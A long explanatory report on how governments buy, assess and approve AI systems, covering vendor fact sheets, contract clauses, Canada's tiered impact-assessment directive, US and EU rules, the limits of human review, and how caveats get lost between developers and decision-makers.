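Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they expect anything they write to a government to become public, since US freedom of information laws let competitors request it. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, one version of the form, warns vendors that their answers may be published. Vendors were most protective of their methods, including the instructions they write for a language model and the way they adapt it. "That's our edge," one said. Small firms often have no legal staff to advise them on what is safe to disclose. Some vendors do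 not have the information because another company built the underlying model.

These reasons justify some omissions better than others. A rival could copy a vendor's instructions to its model, but it probably couldn't copy anything from a table of error rates, though it might quote them in a sales pitch. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had refused to provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups, and even to say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Trade secrecy seems a poor excuse for the second refusal, since the answer would reveal nothing about how the product works.

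Secrecy may not help vendors win business. The vendor that worried most vividly about competitors reading its answers also said that, in its experience with state and local government, companies that share more get better opportunities.

### Whether the form starts a useful conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues think agencies should treat the FactSheet as the start of a conversation with vendors and get their evidence about quality from audits, trials and tests. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", for example, a city can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. The researchers also advise the coalition not to certify products based on these forms alone.

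Earlier interviews by Johnson and colleagues offer some support for this view. Vendors in those cities often left out basic information unless someone asked for it. One team bought a chatbot without ever discussing hallucinations, the false statements that language models can present as fact. The FactSheet mentions hallucinations by name, so it would at least have raised the subject. In another city, a vendor of autonomous drones was open about its product's limitations, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate. This shows that candour can improve a decision, although nothing in the account suggests that a form prompted the vendor's candour.

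The evidence that the form itself leads to better answers is limited and comes mostly from the recollections of people active in the coalition. Kuehnert and colleagues did not follow any purchase from a vague answer through a follow-up question to a decision, and their example about human review is a suggestion for what a city could do.

Follow-up questions can also fail because the buyer does not understand the reply or the vendor refuses to give one. A privacy specialist whose city already asked for performance figures did not know whether a vendor's R-squared, a measure of how closely predictions fit the data, was good or bad. An IT director, given the pseudonym Rebecca, asked a vendor for basic performance information and was told it was "proprietary". Her city's policy made that answer unacceptable and gave her authority over the purchase, so she turned the product down. In other cities,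 the people who reviewed AI could not stop a purchase, and many went ahead after vendors fell short of the city's standards.

A conversation therefore seems to depend more on whether the official asking can say no than on the form. Staff also need to judge the answers. The GovAI Coalition mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* has separate boxes for whether the vendor provided a document and whether it is adequate for the state's use, so reviewers are less likely to mistake a complete form for an adequate one. Officials could also ask other customers. The coalition planned a registry where agencies would report which products they had used and review their experience.

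### Reviewing AI as if it were ordinary software

Many cities examine AI only through their usual software review. Johnson and colleagues found that this review typically covers security, ease of use, set-up and compatibility with the city's other systems. Reviewers do not usually ask whether the product can do what the vendor claims, or whether the data it was trained on resembles the city's cases.

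The omission makes sense for older software. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), guidance based on the same interviews, points out that programmers can in theory make hand-coded software correct by design, but even the developers of a machine-learning system cannot fully predict what it will do. Such a system could pass a security review and still be wrong about a large share of the people it scores.

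Reviewers' questions also depend on the existing concerns in their city. An employee of a city with an established privacy programme said its "privacy lens" led her to ask about training data and consent. Employees of cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke much more favourably about AI for policing.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review. Such a review can cover free and cheap tools that never go through a tender, if employees report them. New questions in a city's tender documents don't affect these tools, because staff get them by accepting the vendor's terms of use.

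A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated, often without renegotiating the terms. This is routine among US states. Kim and Kesari examined more than 600 state AI contracts and found that over four in five came through a single cooperative purchasing programme. The arrangement saves work and can increase bargaining power. But if the government that negotiates the contract forgets to ask for test results, dozens of others may lack them too.

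### Models that the vendor did not build

With most older kinds of machine learning, the organisation that uses a model has typically trained it, or at least controlled the data. Rystrøm and colleagues describe how, with general-purpose models, an outside company takes over the training, data and design. An agency can then adopt AI without employing AI engineers, which is a large part of the appeal. But the agency may also be tempted to rely on the developer's benchmarks, meaning scores on standard tests, and skip testing the system on its own task. They cite New York's MyCity chatbot as a system the city launched without enough testing on the local rules it was supposed to explain.

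A vendor may know little more than the agency about the data used to train the model behind its product. Companies that had built products on models such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not describe the original training data because they had no access to it. Several interviewees suggested adding a standard list of common models to the FactSheet, since "everyone is using GPT". The list would leave vendors with less to write and direct officials to the developer's documents, but vendors still would not know what the training data contained.

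The model card is often the most useful of those documents. It may summarise the training process, the risks the developer identified and the model's benchmark scores, but it describes the model before a vendor adds its own instructions, documents and filters. A city buying a chatbot for business licences would need the model card from the developer, an account of those additions from the vendor, and a test with real questions about licences. Only the test would show how often the finished chatbot gives wrong advice, and the city may have to run that test itself.

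The test results can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. A city that cannot stay on the version it tested may need to repeat the test, so the FactSheet's question about updates deserves more attention than it probably gets.

### Contract terms and tests

A buyer can turn these requests into obligations. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) now requires US federal agencies to do so when they buy large language models. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs. They should also make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

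The memo's narrow purpose is to ensure that models meet the Trump administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An agency could collect all the required documents and still not know how well a product handles the agency's own cases. The memo also concedes that a reseller's information depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

The Department of Energy (2026) goes further in a purchasing letter with the same title. Contracts should include minimum levels of accuracy, and systems must undergo tests for accuracy, bias and security before staff use them in operations. Contractors must also pass the clause on unbiased AI down to every subcontractor. The clause could therefore apply to companies that the department never deals with directly, though perhaps not to a developer that only sells a contractor ordinary access to its model.

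In Europe, buyers can attach ready-made AI clauses to a contract. The version for high-risk systems requires suppliers to disclose detailed performance metrics, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. An earlier template from the European Commission (2023) left acceptance and liability to the main contract, so buyers had to specify in that contract what would happen if the product fell short of requirements.

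A clause that merely requires a system to be "explainable" would be hard to enforce. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that buyers specify what the vendor must explain, to whom and when, and check that the vendor has done so before accepting the product. A contract for case-handling software might require that caseworkers can override every recommendation and that the software records both the recommendation and the caseworker's decision. Caseworkers would test these features on realistic cases before the agency accepted the software. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it on a real purchase.

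There is more evidence about how rare such terms are than about whether they work. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% concerned transparency (including audits and reporting), and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. There were about 200 transparency provisions, or nearly one per contract, so many of the contracts may have had one. Only about 90 provisions concerned fairness and accountability, so more than half of the contracts had none of these.

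Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. The state's contract had no meaningful provisions for transparency, bias testing or independent audits, which Kim and Kesari argue could have exposed the errors early. That is plausible, but a right to audit helps only if someone uses it. The Open Contracting Partnership warns in *Contract clauses*, its advice for government buyers, that even the strictest contract is not a failsafe. Unrealistic demands can also prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

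By testing a product itself, an agency can get evidence even if the vendor is unwilling to explain the product. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues used a gunshot-detection system whose vendor supplied neither performance evaluations nor advice on how to assess it. City employees devised their own measures and monitored the system themselves. An official in another city valued this kind of work because it protects against selective reporting. However, seven of the 19 interviewees thought vendors should do it, and some doubted that their city had the skills or the time.

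Those employees were testing a system that their city had already bought. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) recommends a paid pilot before full deployment, with results from real-world use instead of controlled benchmarks. A city that commits only to the pilot can see those results before it decides whether to sign the larger contract.

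## Rules on who must be informed and who must approve

A test result can influence the decision whether to deploy an AI system only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it, and AI reviewers in some US cities had no such power. Some governments have binding written rules on which systems need an assessment, who receives it and who has to approve.

### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has set such a rule for Canada's federal departments since 2019. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for the government, and the secretariat is its staff. The directive applies when a system makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government amended it on June 24, 2025, partly to make senior officials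 more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until June 24, 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, and it applies to pilots whose outputs affect real people. It covers a generative AI tool that summarises a client's file for the officer who decides on it, but not a chatbot that directs people to government websites. The directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces, and it exempts national security systems.

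A department begins by completing a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
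| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate, probably reversible | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with separate reports |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Explanation for people refused a benefit | General, published | Individual | Individual | Individual |
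| Who makes the final decision | The system may | The system may | A human | A human |
| Who approves the system | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant. The 2023 text of the directive required no approval for the two lower levels. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for the 2025 amendment, assigned approval at those levels to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that would use the system.

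### One system on its way to approval

Suppose the agency with 10,000 benefit applications from the earlier example is a Canadian department. Its model flags 1,000 applications for checking, 700 of them wrongly. An officer still makes every decision, but the directive applies because the flag influences her work.

The project team has to consult the department's lawyers before it builds or buys anything. It fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase. The example below uses the real maximum scores with invented answers.

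| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | This system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

A score of 92 is 54% of the maximum, so the system is at Level III. The questions about impact, which cover effects on people's rights, health and income, account for less than a third of the available points. The questions about data are worth slightly more.

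The department now needs at least one expert reviewer. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first checks the questionnaire against the evidence, and continues only after the department has dealt with any discrepancies that affect the questionnaire. The department must also analyse the system's effects on different groups, which should reveal the higher rate of false flags in group A. If the reviewer calls this a major issue, the department will often have to make substantial changes before launch.

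The project lead then writes a response to the review, and the assistant deputy minister considers both documents. Before launch, the team completes the questionnaire again to make sure it describes the system they actually built, and publishes the result. The deputy head decides whether the system may operate. If the department wants to use the model for a different benefit, it has to update the assessment, but routine retraining does not require an update.

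Small changes in the answers could remove the need for the deputy head's approval. A system that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards gets a 15% deduction from its risk score. Here, 62 of the 77 points would be enough. The risk score would fall from 92 to 78.2, which is 46% of the maximum, and the system would drop to Level II. The directive would then no longer require the deputy head to approve the system or a human to make the final decision, which is one of the strongest safeguards.

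The deduction also raises the number of points a system needs to reach Level IV, the top level, from about 128 to about 150.

The rule for unknown answers is even harder to defend. If a department does not know the answer to a question, it must select the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for questions about risk, not knowing the answer can lower the system's score. If a vendor refused to disclose details worth eight points in the example, the score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the system would again be at Level II, which could mean that a less senior official approves it.

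### What the Canadian approver receives

A deputy head who saw only "54%, Level III" would not learn how often the flags are wrong. The department is supposed to give the reviewer the model's performance figures, so the review may include them. But under the peer review guide, the review and the department's response go to the assistant deputy minister, and the guide does not specify what the deputy head or the Treasury Board receives. The 2024 draft added a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent. The assistant deputy minister, who runs the programme, would approve this assurance and send it to the secretariat before launch.

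Reviewers check the assessment, but they are not very independent of the department, which chooses them and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, and the department must deal with any conflict before it signs an agreement. Reviewers assess the supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a system can pass without anyone outside the project rerunning its tests. The secretariat oversees compliance across the government, and the public can read the questionnaire and either the full review or a summary.

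The weakest point is probably Level II. The assistant deputy minister is responsible for completing the assessment and for the programme that would use the system. Under the 2024 draft, the same person also approves the system, so nobody above the programme has to agree.

If a department wants an exception to a requirement, the assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must support the request. It then goes to a government-wide review board.

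### The visa triage system

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from people outside the country. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official documents about this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The model sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find an applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer screens every application before the final decision and makes all refusals. Officers do not see the model's analysis or the rules it applies, which is similar to the arrangement at Britain's DWP. The department's questionnaire put the system at Level II and rated its effects on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the model only sorts applications and makes positive decisions.

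That reasoning covers refusals but not delays. If the model speeds up simple applications, the remaining applicants may have to wait longer. The published assessment gives little detail on how the sorting affects processing, and it does not explain which features the model uses or how it defines complexity. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer. The government reported that its 2025 update of the questionnaire gave departments more space to explain impacts and safeguards, but an approver who reads mostly ticked boxes still learns little about daily work. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, similarly argues that outputs alone are often not enough to hold an agency to account when its workflows remain undocumented.

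The expert review was more informative. Canada's National Research Council identified the model as a decision tree, described how the department had trained and tested it, and called the approach "excellent, simple and clear". The reviewers also recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain. The public can read the reasons for this choice. But the review was mainly about the modelling and covered little of how officers reach their decisions.

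Applicants on Reddit tried to work out what they could not find in any of these documents. Some compared bank balances to guess how much money was enough. Others used strangers' waiting times to predict their own, including a pregnant woman who wanted her parents to arrive before the birth. Das and colleagues conclude that the official rating does not match what applicants experience.

The posts are weak evidence about the model. Only about 5% of some 3,200 posts concerned visitor visas, and the applicants rarely discussed algorithms. They complained about refusals, which officers make, and about delays, which could have many causes. The study does show that a department can follow the procedure and publish its documents while the people affected still do not understand how it decides.

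The Canadian Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and automated decision-making in Immigration Law*, a letter from its immigration section, praised the directive but urgently called for rules in immigration legislation as well. The directive is government policy, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that ignores it.

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) separates high-impact uses of AI in federal agencies from all other uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment in a way that reflects real use, complete an impact assessment, and monitor it afterwards. They must also train its operators and give people a way to appeal.

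The impact assessment covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects on rights. It also includes the results of a review by someone in the agency who was not directly involved in developing the system. An official in the same agency receives this information and has to accept the remaining risk, but no outside body has to confirm the results before launch.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use. The officer must explain in writing why meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget. Canada sends waiver requests to a board outside the department. The American process is faster, but a chief AI officer who is also supposed to promote AI in the agency has a reason to grant waivers.

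The US and Canada also have different rules for pilots. The US memo lets the chief AI officer exempt a pilot that is limited in scale and duration, whereas Canada's directive applies as soon as a pilot affects real people. An American agency leader may therefore see results from real cases before anyone has completed the full assessment. Those results can improve the later decision, but the people in the pilot have less protection.

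### British defence and the European Union

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (2024), its directive on dependable AI, requires approval from more senior people when a system's ethical risks are more serious. Each part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams inside the ministry must assess the ethical risks of their systems. The ministry's outside ethics panel can advise but cannot approve or block a system.

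The EU's AI Act regulates public bodies but does not specify which of their officials must approve a system. Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk AI, such as a system that decides who gets a benefit, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment covers who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what the public body will do if something goes wrong. The public body then notifies a national regulator of the results, but it does not need the regulator's permission to use the system.

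Public bodies will also have to register their use of high-risk systems, keep the systems' logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that an amendment in July had postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first date matters more for most agencies, because the second covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's original bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

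### What happened in two US departments

Rules about approval need an office that can enforce them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined whether the Department of Defense has such an office. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Its chief digital and AI officer is responsible for policy and oversight, but the military services and defence agencies do most of the work.

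GAO found that the chief officer faced problems with collaboration and staffing. The officer runs a forum where different parts of the department are supposed to resolve concerns about responsible AI. GAO recommended defining who does what in that forum and how often it meets. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar problems.

The chief officer also no longer reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-in-command. Since August 2025 the officer has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so a warning about a system may have to pass through one more person, whose own job is to develop technology. The department's January 2026 strategy emphasises speed and calls for an "AI first" fighting force. GAO's findings suggest that a concern could be held up before it reaches the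 department's leaders, but they are about how the department organises its oversight and do not show that it approved an unsafe system.

Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) examined the inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They concluded that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. A poor inventory also weakens the other requirements, because an oversight body cannot ask for the impact assessment of a system it has never heard of.

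### Human review as a condition of approval

Officials often approve a system because a person will check its output. Canada requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels, and its immigration department cited its officers' involvement to justify a low rating. Such a check is effective only if the reviewer will have enough time and authority to do it properly.

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because cuts had left too few staff and contractors (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal access rights and continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event supported keeping humans in the loop.

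Rojas was speaking mainly about IT and security, and one official's remark does not show that benefit offices have dropped human review. His suggestion may be reasonable for an agent that monitors a computer network. But minimal access rights would do little to help a benefit applicant whom a model has wrongly flagged.

Staff cuts can weaken human review without anyone changing the rules. In the benefits model example, checking 1,000 flagged applications for half an hour each takes 500 hours. If cuts leave only 200 hours, each application gets 12 minutes. The department could still truthfully report that a person reviews every flag. Someone who approved the system based on half-hour checks would need to know about the change.

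The data protection supervisor for EU institutions (EDPS, 2026) advises that oversight should be more formal and robust where the risk is high, and that its effectiveness depends on how an organisation designs it and carries it out. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of the supervisor's earlier report, warns against assuming that a system will operate only under the conditions its designers expected. A reviewer who relies on a checklist of familiar errors may therefore miss new ones.

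*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI (London's public-sector technology office) and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that in Britain special legal rights, including a right to human intervention, apply to significant decisions that are "solely automated". Human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, so agencies might be tempted to add a token reviewer. LOTI therefore insists that review must be meaningful, timely and competent. An approver could test this by asking how many cases each reviewer will handle in a day and how often reviewers overruled the system in the pilot.

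### The case for tiers, and the objection

The best argument for tiered approval is that senior officials have little time. No minister could read assessments of 378 systems, and one who had to sign them all would probably sign most without reading them. Tiers reserve senior officials' time for the systems that could do the most harm. They also create a record and make a specific person responsible, which many of the agencies in earlier studies lacked. The Canadian procedure brings in lawyers before a contract exists, when it is still easy to refuse.

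The objection to these rules is that the procedure becomes a formality. The team that wants the system fills in the form, the department picks the reviewer, and the approver receives documents that mostly describe compliance. A director who sees every box ticked may feel safer approving a system than she would after a frank conversation about its errors.

Both are plausible, and which one prevails seems to depend on details that the tiers don't specify. The objection is strongest where the approver runs the programme, as at Canada's Level II, and where missing information lowers the risk score. Canada could fix the second problem by scoring an unknown answer as the highest risk until the department finds the answer. Vendors would then have a reason to respond, because not answering could send their product to a more senior official.

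## How information is lost between developers and decision-makers

Approval rules can ensure that a senior official receives a document, but the official may still not learn what the developers know. Sometimes developers are deliberately selling a project, but much information is also lost when everyone is honest. Most of the detailed research on this comes from the Netherlands, and much of it is based on interviews with the people who build and manage public algorithms.

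### Who takes part

For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector: three developers, five managers and three advisers. Ten worked on social security projects, such as allocating benefits or detecting fraud, and one worked in education. The researchers wanted to know who took part in decisions that could lead to discrimination, and they counted almost any design choice as a possible example.

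They labelled passages in the transcripts by role, task and stage of the project. This produced seven roles.

| Role | What someone in this role does | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Researches, designs or builds the algorithm | 189 |
| End-user | Uses the system at work | 107 |
| Policymaker | Designs policy and oversees how staff carry it out | 92 |
| Manager | Supervises the project and its documentation | Between 22 and 92 |
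| Adviser | Comments on the system from a technical, ethical or practical point of view | Between 22 and 92 |
| Requester | Commissions the project and pays for it | Between 22 and 92 |
| Data subject | Lives with the system's effects, usually as a citizen | 22 |

The ten tasks were making technical decisions, advising, controlling risks such as discrimination, involving other people, doing research, setting goals, analysing bias, using the model, auditing, and making the go/no-go decision. Interviewees mentioned developers more than any other role for every task except using the model. This included the go/no-go decision, which one would expect developers to inform but not make. In some projects it was unclear who made the final decision, or on what basis.

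These counts reflect only how developers, managers and advisers describe their projects, because the researchers interviewed nobody in the role of end-user, policymaker or citizen. Talkative interviewees also add more mentions than terse ones. In most of the projects, the end-users and the policymakers were the same people, so the figures of 107 and 92 do not describe two separate groups.

The counts suggest that citizens rarely come to mind when people close to a project describe it. They do not show that developers had nearly nine times as much influence as citizens, because they include remarks that a group was absent. If someone said that end-users were missing from the development phase, for example, that still counted as a link between end-users and development. Some of the 22 mentions of data subjects are probably complaints that nobody consulted them. Monitoring after launch came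 up only ten times, compared with 90 for evaluation, though some of the projects may not have got that far.

### Marking what is missing

Counting could not distinguish what was present from what was missing, so Dankloff and colleagues built a framework in which an analyst can mark any of six elements as missing. The elements are actors, roles, skills, tasks, phases and information exchange. An actor is a person or organisation, and a role is a function that an actor fills. One actor can fill several roles. A skill is the expertise a task requires, and each task belongs to a phase of the project. Information exchange is the communication between actors.

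One developer described how their team was building a model for a municipality, apparently to identify people at risk of poverty. The team discussed performance measures with the municipality, but two team members made the final choice. They struggled to get a clear answer about how the municipality would use the model, and they did not monitor what it did with the results.

| Element | Present | Missing |
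|---|---|---|
| Phase | Evaluation, before deployment | – |
| Task | Choosing how to judge the model | – |
| Actor | Two members of the development team | Someone from the municipality at the final choice |
| Role | Developer | Policymaker |
| Skill | Statistics | Knowing which errors do more harm in practice |
| Information exchange | The municipality's early suggestions | How the municipality will use the results |

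The missing information matters because the right measure depends on the use. If the municipality wants to offer help, overlooking a family in poverty is probably the worse mistake, so the team should aim for high recall. If it wants to investigate people, false alarms do more damage, so precision matters more. The two developers had to choose a measure without knowing the use, so they partly decided which mistakes the municipality would make.

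The framework is useful because different gaps need different remedies. An official who lacks a skill may need training, while one who is absent needs to be invited. But someone still has to judge who and what should have been included. The researchers applied the framework only to their own interviews and did not follow a project to see whether filling a gap changed the decision.

### Developers who end up deciding

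Dankloff and colleagues found three patterns. In the first, developers take on work that belongs to someone else. A developer who chooses the variables for a fraud model is acting as an adviser on fraud, perhaps without knowing much about benefits. One manager said that managers "rely on the technical teams' judgment" about error rates and bias, and called the question of when a model is good enough a grey area. The developers did not necessarily want this power, and several people on the technical side complained that they could not get enough guidance from the agencies they worked for.

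The reliance is partly a result of the second pattern, in which policymakers and end-users cannot interpret a system's limitations. An adviser on a fraud project was unsure whether inspectors understood why the model had put certain cases on their list. The adviser also found it hard to explain that a "true positive" might be someone who had committed fraud or someone who had been unable to fill in the forms properly. An official who assumes every true positive is a fraudster will think the model is better than it is, and no table of error rates will correct that, because the mistake is in the case labels.

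The third pattern is the absence of citizens. One manager said citizens did not participate directly, described past consultation with a citizens' council as mostly conflict, and wanted to get its members out of "anger mode". Another interviewee recalled that citizens had rejected a municipality's model without understanding it, and said they gave "a general no to technology" when they should have asked a targeted question.

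That interviewee may have been right about those citizens. But a go/no-go decision is about whether to use a model at all, so a general refusal is relevant to it. If the project team records the refusal as a misunderstanding, an agency leader will hear that citizens need more information and may never hear that they said no. So information is also lost on its way from the public to the agency.

### How caveats disappear on the way up

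Even when the right people are all involved, a report changes as it moves through an organisation. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called one reason for this "uncertainty absorption". Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion, which the next person treats as a fact and builds on.

Suppose the developers of the benefits model from the earlier example test it before launch on 100 flagged applications and find that 30 contain an error. That gives a precision of 30%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between 22% and 40%. Six of the 31 flags in group A are right (19%), compared with 24 of the 69 in group B (35%). A gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten even if the model were equally precise for both groups, so the test does not settle whether the difference is real. The results might then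 be passed on as follows.

| From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Project manager | "Somewhere between 22% and 40% of flags are right. The model looks worse for group A, but we tested too few cases to be sure." |
| Project manager | Head of benefits | "About 30% of flags are right. We found no significant difference between the groups." |
| Head of benefits | Director | "It does six times better than random checks, and the team found no bias." |
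| Director | Council | "We have tested the system. It works and it is fair." |

Nobody in this chain lies, and each message is a reasonable short version of the one before, yet "we cannot tell" has become "there is no difference". To a statistician, "no significant difference" means chance could explain the gap. The head of benefits could easily take it to mean the gap is too small to matter. This loss of information matters because the problem was easy to solve. A test on 1,000 flags with the same proportions would have left little doubt about group A, but the director had no reason to ask for one.

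March and Simon did not regard this as a malfunction, since an organisation could hardly operate if everyone at the top had to examine all the evidence. But someone who receives only a conclusion can't check it and has to decide how far to trust the sender, so whoever interprets the evidence gains influence. They also expected evidence to be reduced to conclusions closer to its source when it is complex and the organisation has no good language for it. Machine learning fits that description well, which may help explain why the managers in the Dutch interviews let technical colleagues judge when a model was good enough.

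The ICO recommends giving senior managers assurances, which are also conclusions without the evidence. The Dutch interviewers did not trace any report from one level to the next, so they did not observe uncertainty absorption, though it plausibly explains what they heard.

A caveat that reaches decision-makers may also have little effect. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the literature offers little guidance on how documented uncertainty should affect the conditions for deploying a system. It is also unclear whether people who see a statement of uncertainty rely on the system more sensibly or just become overconfident in the statement. A director who reads "between 22% and 40%" still has to work out whether 22% would be good enough, probably without guidance from the report.

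### The police officers who explained the predictions

The most detailed account of people passing on a model's results is *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), a study of the Dutch police. One of the researchers spent 31 months following a group of intelligence officers in a large city. Data scientists in a different building had developed a system that predicted where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were likely, and showed the results as coloured squares on a map. Local police managers were meant to plan their staff's work around the predictions, but they hardly looked at the map.

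The intelligence officers had to explain the map's predictions to the managers. Until then, the officers had mostly searched databases on behalf of colleagues, and the data scientists assumed they could interpret the map without knowing how the model worked. The officers began by copying every prediction into a document because they were afraid to leave out one that might prove right. They also assumed the managers knew what the predictions were based on. The managers found the lists too long and tended to ignore them.

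The officers then tried to find out why the model made each prediction, because the reason affected what the police should do. If the model was responding to a high number of past burglaries in an area, patrols might help, but if it was responding to signs of wealth, it might be better to warn residents to improve their locks. The data scientists supplied a list of the model's variables, but it did not show which ones had mattered for a given prediction. So the officers searched police records for likely reasons. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added details such as weak locks or possible suspects.

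The managers liked the new version. When the station won a national award for cutting burglaries by 47% in a year, they gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although the fall may have had other causes.

The officers eventually largely stopped using the predictions and based their advice on their own Excel tool, which used no machine learning. They showed the managers a single slide with a recommendation and did not mention the switch, because their department head thought the managers should not be bothered with such details. Waardenburg and colleagues found that the managers never noticed the change.

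This is a more extreme form of uncertainty absorption, because the officers passed on a conclusion and also replaced the evidence behind it. It would have undermined any decision about whether to keep the system. A manager could have sincerely recommended extending the system, but would have been praising the officers' own work.

The data scientists also missed information. The officers worked out that when a burglary happened at an unknown time between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., the model counted it as an 8 a.m. burglary, which explained why it predicted so many for the morning. They suggested a different method, but the data scientists replied that their own was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer reported that the model predicted car break-ins in a place where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that it was a parking area. An agency leader deciding about the system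 would have wanted to hear about both problems.

Waardenburg and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they attribute the officers' failure to an "impassable knowledge boundary" created by the opaque model. The model was a logistic regression, a common statistical method that gives each variable a weight, so the data scientists could probably have listed the variables that contributed most to a prediction. One officer said that even the top three would help. The two groups met only about twice a year, and the data scientists saw no need for the officers to understand the model, so much of the boundary may have come from how the police organised the work.

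The close observation covers one station, but towards the end of the fieldwork intelligence officers from other stations were also talking about replacing the predictions. Veale's interviewees had described a similar arrangement, in which local officers reviewed crime maps, as a way to improve decisions. Such a review can improve decisions, but someone has to tell the managers how much of the advice still comes from the model.

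### Words that mean different things

Some information is lost even when the message arrives word for word. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design about two terms common in policy documents, "explainability" (whether people can understand a system) and "contestability" (whether they can challenge it). The experts sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or contest a decision, into groups of their own choosing. They also discussed an algorithm that the French welfare agency uses to look for fraud.

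The experts used "explainability" in two senses. Descriptive explainability covers how the system works technically. Normative explainability covers the reasons for a decision and for using the system at all, including who is responsible for it. One expert pointed out that describing how a system reached a decision does not show that the decision is legitimate.

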